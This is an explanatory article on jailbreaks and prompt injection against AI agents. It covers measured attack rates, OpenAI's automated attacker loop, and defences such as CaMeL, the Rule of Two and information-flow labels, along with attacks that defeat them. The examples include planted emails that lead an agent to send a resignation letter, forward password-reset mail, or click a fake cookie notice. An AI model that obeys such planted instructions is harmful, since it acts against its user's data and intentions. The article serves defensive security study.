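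Access returned on 1 July. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had confirmed the change. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

Anthropic says the jailbreak was minor. Every other model it tested, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. It also says the technique got past its classifiers only for requests in what it calls the safety margin, which are probably harmless but blocked as a precaution. Anthropic made this margin wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Bansal reports in *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Ships Tiered Cyber Safeguards* that the classifiers diverted under 5% of requests to a weaker model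 at launch, and that a bug bounty of more than 1,000 hours found no universal jailbreak.

Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, reports that 11 narrower jailbreaks already known to the security group 0DIN worked on Fable 5 on its first day. The group had counted 130 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 91 for Opus 4.8. The suspension cut short the tests of Fable 5, so less testing may explain part of the drop from 91 to 11. Anthropic wrote that it is "probably impossible" to make any model fully robust to jailbreaks.

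If some jailbreaks are inevitable, companies and governments need a way to decide which ones are emergencies. After the model's return, Anthropic published a draft scale that rates hacking-related jailbreaks from 0 to 4. The rating depends on how much a jailbreak lets an attacker do beyond what her existing tools allow, how many kinds of task it works for, how much skill it takes to use and how easy it is to find. A jailbreak that scores zero on the first factor is rated zero overall. For example, a jailbreak that led a model to find the software flaw Log4Shell would have been serious in December 2021, before anyone else could find the flaw, but would score zero now because every scanner detects it.

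Amazon's finding would score at or near zero under that rule if Anthropic is right about the other models. Anthropic drafted the rule after the suspension and has an interest in a scale that would have prevented it. The rule is still sound in principle, because a jailbreak does little harm if it yields only what a free tool already provides. But it also gives jailbreaks of protected models lower scores as more unprotected models reach the same level, even though the world has become more dangerous.

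### Prompt injection across model generations

Developers publish their own measurements of prompt injection in system cards, the safety documents that accompany new models. Readers can use these figures to compare two models on the same test, but not to rank companies, because each company chooses its own attacks, tasks and number of attempts.

| Test | Model | Attempts | Attacks that succeeded |
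|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, indirect injection | GPT-5.6 Sol | Average per query | 3.77% |
| OpenAI, indirect injection | GPT-6 Astra | Average per query | 0.21% |
| Anthropic, agent that operates a computer screen | Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | 17.8% |
| Anthropic, agent that operates a computer screen | Claude Opus 4.6 | 200 | 78.6% |
| Anthropic, agent that operates a computer screen | Claude Opus 4.6 with added safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
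| Anthropic, coding agent | Claude Opus 4.6, with or without added safeguards | 200 | 0% |

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports the Astra result as a 99.79% success rate for the defender. Planted instructions worked about one-eighteenth as often as on GPT-5.6 Sol, released only a few months earlier. If attempts were independent, an attacker making 100 of them would have a 98% chance of succeeding at least once against Sol and a 19% chance against Astra. OpenAI doesn't give a result for 100 attempts at the same goal, so these numbers only show the scale of the change. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* notes that such percentages are not the probability of a breach in a real product.

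Some of the improvement may be specific to the test. The attacks came from GPT-Red, a model that OpenAI trains to attack its other models, and OpenAI used the same approach to train Astra. An attacker using different methods might do better. In OpenAI's separate jailbreak tests, half of the fixed prompts came from an attacker that had been kept out of training. Astra still refused most of those, which is some evidence that the resistance carries over. Earlier progress is hard to trace because OpenAI has dropped two older injection tests that recent models had nearly mastered.

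In the Claude figures, which SuperAlign took from Anthropic's tests, the attacks' success depended heavily on the number of attempts. But about a fifth of the attacks on the screen-operating agent failed even after 200 attempts, because here too some goals were much harder than others. The added safeguards stopped only about a quarter of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded.

The agent's task matters at least as much. No attack succeeded against the same model in the coding test, and it did not reveal its secret in the public challenge described earlier, despite about 6,000 hostile emails. An agent that operates a screen has to interpret whatever appears there and can click on nearly anything. A company therefore learns very little about the security of the agent it is about to install if its supplier says only that the model "resists prompt injection."

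### Attacking and retraining in a loop

In December 2025, nine months before Astra's release, OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) described how the company makes the agent in its Atlas web browser harder to attack. The agent can read pages, click and type on the user's behalf.

OpenAI uses reinforcement learning to train a language model to write prompt injections. When this attacking model proposes a text, a simulator runs the browser agent on it and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacking model uses the record to revise the text, and may repeat this several times before finalizing it. OpenAI then trains the agent to ignore the attacks that worked, releases the updated agent and starts again. Some attacks also lead to changes outside the model, such as better monitoring.

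In one attack found this way, an email in the user's inbox contained an instruction to send her chief executive a resignation letter. When she later asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, it read the email and sent the letter.

The loop gives OpenAI advantages over outsiders. Its attacking model has access to the agent's hidden reasoning and can use far more computing power than most criminals could afford. The attacking model also improves whenever OpenAI's models do. According to OpenAI, it found strategies that had not appeared in the company's human testing or in outside reports.

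But the loop can fix only the attacks it finds. An agent stays the same between updates, so an outsider can study it for weeks, and she needs just one attack that OpenAI's model missed. Training against many attacks makes such an attack rarer and harder to find, but can't rule it out. OpenAI writes that prompt injection, like scams, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and that it aims to keep making attacks harder. It also advises users to keep the agent logged out of websites where possible and to give it narrow tasks, which limits the damage when an attack works.

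### Are injections like scams?

OpenAI's comparison with scams is reasonable in one respect. Nobody has found a way to make people immune to fraud, but people still use email and banks. Banks delay or cap unusual transfers and sometimes refund victims, and most people are careful most of the time. A business can likewise use an agent that is occasionally fooled, if its mistakes are rare and limited.

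The comparison is less reassuring because everyone who uses the same model is exposed to the same flaws, whereas a flaw in one person's judgement mostly affects that person. Suppose a fraudster sends a fake invoice to a million people and 1% of them pay. She has 10,000 victims and couldn't have known in advance who they would be. Now suppose a million people use the same mail assistant, and 1% of the injections an attacker writes succeed against it. The attacker can subscribe to the assistant, try a few hundred injections on her own mailbox and send everyone one that works. In the worst case, it succeeds against all million users.

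In practice, the copies don't behave identically, because users make different requests and have different mail in the context, and the software usually picks tokens with some randomness. When Hughes and colleagues reused jailbreaks that had succeeded once, the jailbreaks worked only about 30% of the time. An injection with the same success rate would still work in about 300,000 of the million mailboxes.

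Repairs spread in the same way as flaws. When OpenAI retrained the Atlas agent, every user received the new version, whereas a public warning about a scam reaches only some of the people who need it, and many of them forget it. The attacker's cost per target therefore depends heavily on how quickly the developer responds. Suppose an attacker spends $14,000 to find an injection that works on most copies of an assistant. Using it on a million mailboxes would cost her 1.4 cents each, but if the developer blocks it after the first thousand, the cost rises to $14 each, which may be more than an ordinary mailbox is worth to her.

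## System designs that hold even when the model is deceived

The defences described so far try to make a model, or a filter beside it, harder to fool. A developer can also assume that some planted email will eventually fool the model, and build the surrounding software so that little harm follows. The NCSC recommends this approach. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) turns it into a strict principle: once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger a damaging action. Ordinary code, which an attacker can't persuade, enforces the limit.

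### Privileges that drop

The simplest way to apply the principle is to lower a model's privileges to those of the least trusted person whose words it has read. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, trace this rule to a model of computer security that K. J. Biba published in 1977. Suppose the mail assistant's owner has level 2 and strangers have level 1. The assistant starts each session at level 2, and whenever it reads something, the software sets

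new level = min(current level, author's level).

Sending mail requires level 2, so after the assistant reads a stranger's email, the software refuses every call the model makes to the send tool for the rest of the session. The stranger couldn't have sent mail from the owner's account herself, and this rule stops her from doing it through the model.

An agent can easily drop its privileges too late. In *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, Dongol (2026) examined 25 small example agents using a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a mathematical argument. One agent read a stranger's email, then a secret, and then gave up its send tool, so an instruction planted in the email could make it send the secret before the tool was gone. Giving up the tool after reading the email but before reading the secret was still too late, because the agent might already hold private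 data from an earlier session. Dongol proved that an agent is secure if, at the first untrusted read, the software withdraws every tool an injection could call and never restores them.

"Secure" here means that an outsider learns nothing from an injection that she couldn't have learned from the same agent running a model that ignores planted instructions. The proof assumes that the agent follows a plan fixed in advance, that each injection triggers a single call, that the secrets don't affect when the model obeys, and that the outsider can't time the agent's messages. The proof covers leaks but not other damage, such as deleted files.

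### The Rule of Two

An owner who wants her assistant to answer strangers' mail can't use it under the privilege rule, because it has to read the mail first. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) gives developers more choice. Within one session, an agent may have at most two of these properties:

- It processes untrusted input.
- It has access to private data or sensitive systems.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside world.

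If a task needs all three, the agent needs human supervision or some other reliable check. Meta applies the rule to an assistant much like the one in the running example. The assistant could read mail only from trusted senders, or work in a test environment that contains no private data. Or it could read everything, but send mail only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft.

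The rule resembles Willison's lethal trifecta, but its last property covers any change the agent can make. It would therefore apply to the offline assistant that can delete its owner's files, which the trifecta doesn't cover. Each way of complying has a weakness. If the agent reads only messages from trusted senders, a friend may still forward a stranger's message or lose control of her account. A mail assistant without access to private mail can do little. Restricting what the agent can do on its own often depends on a person reading drafts carefully. Meta acknowledges that users may confirm a warning blindly, and that the rule doesn't prevent lesser harms such as misinformation in the agent's answers.

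### One model plans and another reads

In 2023 Willison proposed splitting the assistant into two models. A privileged model receives the owner's request and can use tools, but never sees untrusted text. A quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools. Ordinary software stores the quarantined model's answers under names such as VAR1, so the privileged model can instruct the software to send VAR1 to a colleague without seeing its contents.

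Debenedetti and colleagues developed this into a system called CaMeL in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). Suppose the owner writes that Priya asked for a file this week and that the assistant should send it to her. The privileged model sees only this request and the list of tools. It writes a short program, roughly like this:

```
address  = look_up_contact("Priya")
messages = search_mail("Priya", since="Monday")
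name     = ask_quarantined_model("Which file does Priya want?", messages)
file     = open_file(name)
send_mail(to=address, attachment=file)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line. The search finds Priya's email and one from a stranger that mentions Priya and includes an instruction to forward the owner's password-reset messages and delete the evidence. The quarantined model reads both emails. Even if the stranger fools it completely, it can only return text, which the interpreter stores as "name". No line of the program forwards other messages or deletes anything, and the stranger can't add one because the privileged model finished the program before anything untrusted arrived.

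But the stranger can still influence the file name. She might get the quarantined model to answer "passwords.txt", and the program would then send the owner's passwords to Priya. To guard against this, CaMeL's interpreter also tags every value with where it came from and who may read it, and a value computed from others inherits their restrictions. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, the interpreter checks each tool call against a policy, a small function that receives the call, its arguments and their tags, and allows or denies the call. If a policy lets files go only to people who may read them, and only the owner may read "passwords.txt", the interpreter blocks the email.

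According to *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), separating the models prevents an attacker from choosing the agent's actions, while tracking the values, known as information-flow control, prevents her from steering data where it shouldn't go.

### What the guarantee costs

According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, the simulated office and travel benchmark, while under attack. It blocked every injection of the kind it is designed to stop. An undefended agent completed 84% of the tasks, and CaMeL used about 2.8 times as many tokens as that agent.

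That is a small loss in return for a guarantee, but AgentDojo's tasks suit the design. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) found that only 6 of the 97 tasks required the agent to change its plan after reading something. If the owner asks an agent to pay a particular bill, for example, it can plan from the start to open the file and send the money. *AgentDyn* adds 60 harder tasks, with an average of about seven steps. All of them require replanning and include a helpful instruction from a third party, such as a shop's notice to log in before paying. CaMeL and other defences that depend on an initial plan lost much of their usefulness on these tasks. Li and colleagues judged that none of the nine defences they compared performed well enough for real use.

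Planning in advance is harder still for an agent that operates a computer screen, because it normally looks at the screen before every click. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) had the planner write branches for everything the agent might encounter, such as a login page or a cookie notice. The average program had about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 for CaMeL's programs on AgentDojo. On a benchmark of ordinary computer tasks, the system kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models without this protection.

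Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that a general-purpose agent built on current language models can give reliable guarantees. They therefore ask what narrower agents can do safely, and describe six patterns:

| Pattern | How it limits an attacker | What remains possible, or what the user gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | The agent can't respond to anything it finds |
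| Plan, then execute | The model chooses its tool calls before it reads untrusted text | Planted text can still alter the contents of a call, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | A hostile document can still get itself misclassified, and details that don't fit the restricted answer are lost |
| Dual model | The planning model never sees untrusted text, and the reading model has no tools | Planted text can still corrupt the reading model's answers |
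| Code, then execute | The model writes a complete program first, as in CaMeL | Planted text can still corrupt values that the program uses |
| Context minimisation | The software deletes the user's prompt before the model writes its reply | The reply can't draw on the deleted text, and other sources of injection need other defences |

The map-reduce design shows how much security a developer can gain by restricting a task. Suppose an agent has to find this month's invoices and email them to the accounts department. If a model reads each file separately and may answer only whether it is an invoice, an attacker can do no worse with a malicious file than have it sent to accounts, which they could also do by writing a real invoice.

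### What remains unprotected

CaMeL's main guarantee is control-flow integrity. Untrusted text can affect which of the program's existing branches runs, but it can't add a branch or a tool call. This holds however easily the quarantined model is deceived and however many emails the attacker sends, provided the interpreter has no exploitable bugs and the planner sees only trusted text. Training has not produced a guarantee like that. But CaMeL's guarantee doesn't cover several things the owner may care about.

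She can still receive false information. If she asks for a summary of the morning's mail, the program has the quarantined model write one and displays it. A sentence planted in an email could make the summary give a fraudster's telephone number as her bank's new one. She may ring it, even though no tool call has broken a policy. Narisetty and colleagues note that CaMeL's designers explicitly excluded harms of this kind.

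Policies can also be wrong. *ToolFence* (2026) describes attacks that use a permitted tool but change an important argument, such as the payee in a payment. A policy that checks only the tool's name would allow this. The tags can be wrong as well. If the owner pastes a passage from a website into her request, the software treats the passage as hers, and the planner reads whatever it contains.

Information can leak without appearing in any message. Suppose a program visits a website only if the mailbox contains a certain email. The website's owner can tell from the visit whether the email exists. According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL's designers demonstrated two leaks of this general kind against their own system, one of which used an error that the attacker triggered. *The LLMbda Calculus* adds that systems of this type often relax their guarantees to stay usable, so a reviewer has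 to check which guarantees each one still provides.

When a policy can't settle whether an action is safe, the software usually asks the owner. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired people approve unsafe actions, and Microsoft's *Information-flow control* warns that frequent requests make people less vigilant. Most testers in the Anthropic study described earlier let a clearly dangerous command through. Approvals can also be too broad. In one of Dongol's examples, a user called Alice approves a reply, which lets the agent make one call to the send tool. A planted instruction uses that call to send her private data instead of the reply. If her approval covers only the exact message and recipient, the planted instruction can't use it to send anything else.

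The guarantee also depends on the task. Dongol considers an assistant that sends its owner's calendar to anyone who asks for a meeting. An injection that obtains the calendar gives attackers nothing they couldn't get by asking for a meeting, so the assistant counts as secure. The owner may disagree, but her objection is to the task she set.

Some tasks hardly fit these designs. The owner might ask the assistant to follow a README, or to deal with whatever her manager has emailed about. The planner can't write the steps because they are in text it must not read. The owner could approve each step as it comes up, but then she has to make the judgements she wanted the assistant to make. Narisetty and colleagues call this the deepest open problem in the area, because nobody has a principled account of which of these tasks developers can make secure.

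### Attacks on these designs

The designers of these systems have mostly tested them on fixed lists of attacks, a method that made twelve earlier defences look much stronger than they were. Nasr and colleagues left designs with a fixed plan out of their adaptive tests, but Narisetty and colleagues ran a small adaptive test of a related system, Progent. Progent checks each tool call against rules, though a language model writes those rules and can loosen them during a task.

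They used part of AgentDojo and a small open model, Qwen2.5 7B. Attacks succeeded 25.8% of the time without a defence and 4.2% with Progent. They then disguised the planted action as a routine, authorised step, hoping the rule-writing model would permit it. The success rate fell further, to 2.6%, perhaps because the gentler wording was also less persuasive to the agent. Under attack, the agent completed only 27% of its tasks with Progent, compared with 45% without it. The result is encouraging but weak, since it comes from one small model and one style of attack. The researchers also work for a company that builds tools on the same principle.

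Researchers have also found attacks that work against CaMeL-style systems. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system of three agents that each ran CaMeL. An orchestrator took the user's request, a database agent looked things up and a notification agent sent messages. The user asked the system to send Julie a Slack message summarizing the job applicants. An attacker had planted in the database an instruction to email the applicants' details to an outside address.

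The orchestrator and the database agent followed their programs, but the orchestrator's program put the summary, including the planted instruction, into its request to the notification agent. The notification agent treated that request as coming from its user, so its planner read the instruction and added a line that sent the email. The system as a whole failed even though each agent kept its own guarantee. A mail agent's summary could mislead a purchasing agent in much the same way.

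Such failures were rare in the group's wider tests. Attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent ran it separately, and 0.0% with a new protocol that passes untrusted values between agents through a separate channel. Peters-Gill and colleagues also hadn't set any policies, and a rule against emailing applicants' details to strangers might have stopped the attack. But a developer can't assume a system is secure just because each part is.

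Foerster and colleagues attacked their own computer-using version of CaMeL. An attacker who can guess that the program will close a cookie notice can draw a fake one inside an advertisement. The quarantined model returns the position of the fake button, and the program clicks it and opens the attacker's site. *Secure-CUA* (2026) reports a similar attack, in which the user asked the agent to upvote a forum post. A fake notice from a moderator led the quarantined model to return the coordinates of a downvote button on a different post. Neither attack changed the program.

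CaMeL's policies are little help here because a click has no fixed meaning. A policy can check who will receive an email, but a click at a given position may close a notice or delete an account, depending on what is there. To tell which, the software needs a model to interpret the screen, and an attacker can mislead that model. Foerster and colleagues therefore expect any defence against these attacks to be probabilistic, unlike the guarantee about the program's structure.

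### Why these designs do not stop jailbreaks

All these designs protect the user from outsiders. CaMeL treats the user's request as trusted and protects the program generated from it. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker, so CaMeL protects the program that carries out her attack. If the mail assistant's owner presents her request for a fraudulent letter as part of a story, the planner can have the quarantined model write the letter, and the interpreter displays it to her. This happens without any untrusted data entering the system or any tool sending anything to the wrong person.

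Limits on tools can still reduce what a jailbroken agent does. A rule that allows ten emails an hour would slow down the owner's fraud, whatever she persuaded the model to write. But if she wants only the text, the attack succeeds once the text appears on her screen. The action selector prevents this, because a chatbot that can only choose among approved replies never writes anything new. But the developer gives up most of what a language model is for, as with the approved answers that Glukhov and colleagues considered.

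### Use in products by late 2026

OpenAI's Lockdown Mode is the most visible product based on removing abilities. OpenAI announced it for organisations in February 2026 (*Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT*) and extended it to personal accounts in June. It is optional, and OpenAI originally said most users did not need it.

The mode turns off ChatGPT's agent mode and Deep Research tool, stops it from downloading files, and limits web browsing to stored copies of pages. ChatGPT can still read a planted instruction in a stored page, but it can't send private data to the attacker's server by visiting an address there. The mode also stops it from displaying images from the web, which closes the kind of route that EchoLeak used.

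OpenAI's help page *Lockdown Mode* acknowledges that the mode doesn't guarantee that data can't leak, because connected apps and unforeseen combinations of features may still offer a way out. An instruction hidden in an uploaded file can still make an answer wrong. The mode doesn't affect network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and users with personal accounts can switch it off for a single chat. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's new Lockdown Mode lets you disable web access and more* called it "a band-aid, not a fix". That is fair for prompt injection in general, but blocking the last step of a data theft is still very useful to people with sensitive data.

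Some released software now includes information-flow control, but mostly as an option for developers who want to experiment. In May 2026 Microsoft added a system called FIDES to its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents. According to Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026), every piece of content has one label for whether the developer trusts it and another for how private it is. FIDES carries these labels through each tool call and checks them before the next one.

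Microsoft's *Information-flow control* applies such labels to email. Alex's inbox contains early sales figures from Priya and a question about them from Marco, who isn't allowed to see them yet. Alex and Priya may read the first email, and Alex and Marco may read the second. Once the assistant has read both, the people who may see its reply are

{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex},

so the software won't send the reply to Marco without asking. If Priya had copied Marco into her email, the result would have been {Alex, Marco} and the assistant could have replied by itself. The check prevents an honest mistake as well as an attack, and it doesn't depend on the model noticing anything.

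It can also be too restrictive, because a single confidential email limits everything the assistant writes afterwards, even a reply on an unrelated subject. The Agent Framework's version has a more worrying default. If the developer forgot to label a tool, it treats data from that tool as trusted and public. Microsoft marks the feature as experimental and has asked developers whether the default should be stricter.

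GitHub's command-line coding agent also has experimental support, but users must switch it on and it doesn't yet cover all tools. GitHub's MCP server can label the files and bug reports it returns if a developer enables this. GitHub's agentic workflows may come closest to routine use. Microsoft says they enforce information-flow control through similar design choices. Even sandboxes, which confine an agent to part of a computer, are often optional in agent products, according to Sophos' *Inside the lethal trifecta*.

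### Whether removing an ability counts as a patch

Software that refuses every tool call is perfectly secure by Dongol's definition, but it isn't a final patch, because a final patch has to leave the system useful. Whether a milder restriction counts as a final patch depends on what the owner wanted the system to do.

If a user only wants summaries of her mail, a developer can remove the assistant's send and delete tools and block the window that displays the summaries from contacting outside sites. A planted email then can't make the assistant send or delete anything. Removing the tools permanently prevents those harms for that assistant, though a planted email can still distort a summary.

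Parameterised queries also removed an ability, but programmers accept them as a complete fix for SQL injection because nobody wanted a name typed into a search form to act as a command. The owner of a full mail assistant does want emails to lead to actions, such as sending a file, accepting a meeting or paying an invoice. If she specifies the action in advance, CaMeL can allow it and, within its assumptions, permanently stop strangers from adding others. It can't provide that protection if she wants the assistant to read an email and decide what to do next.
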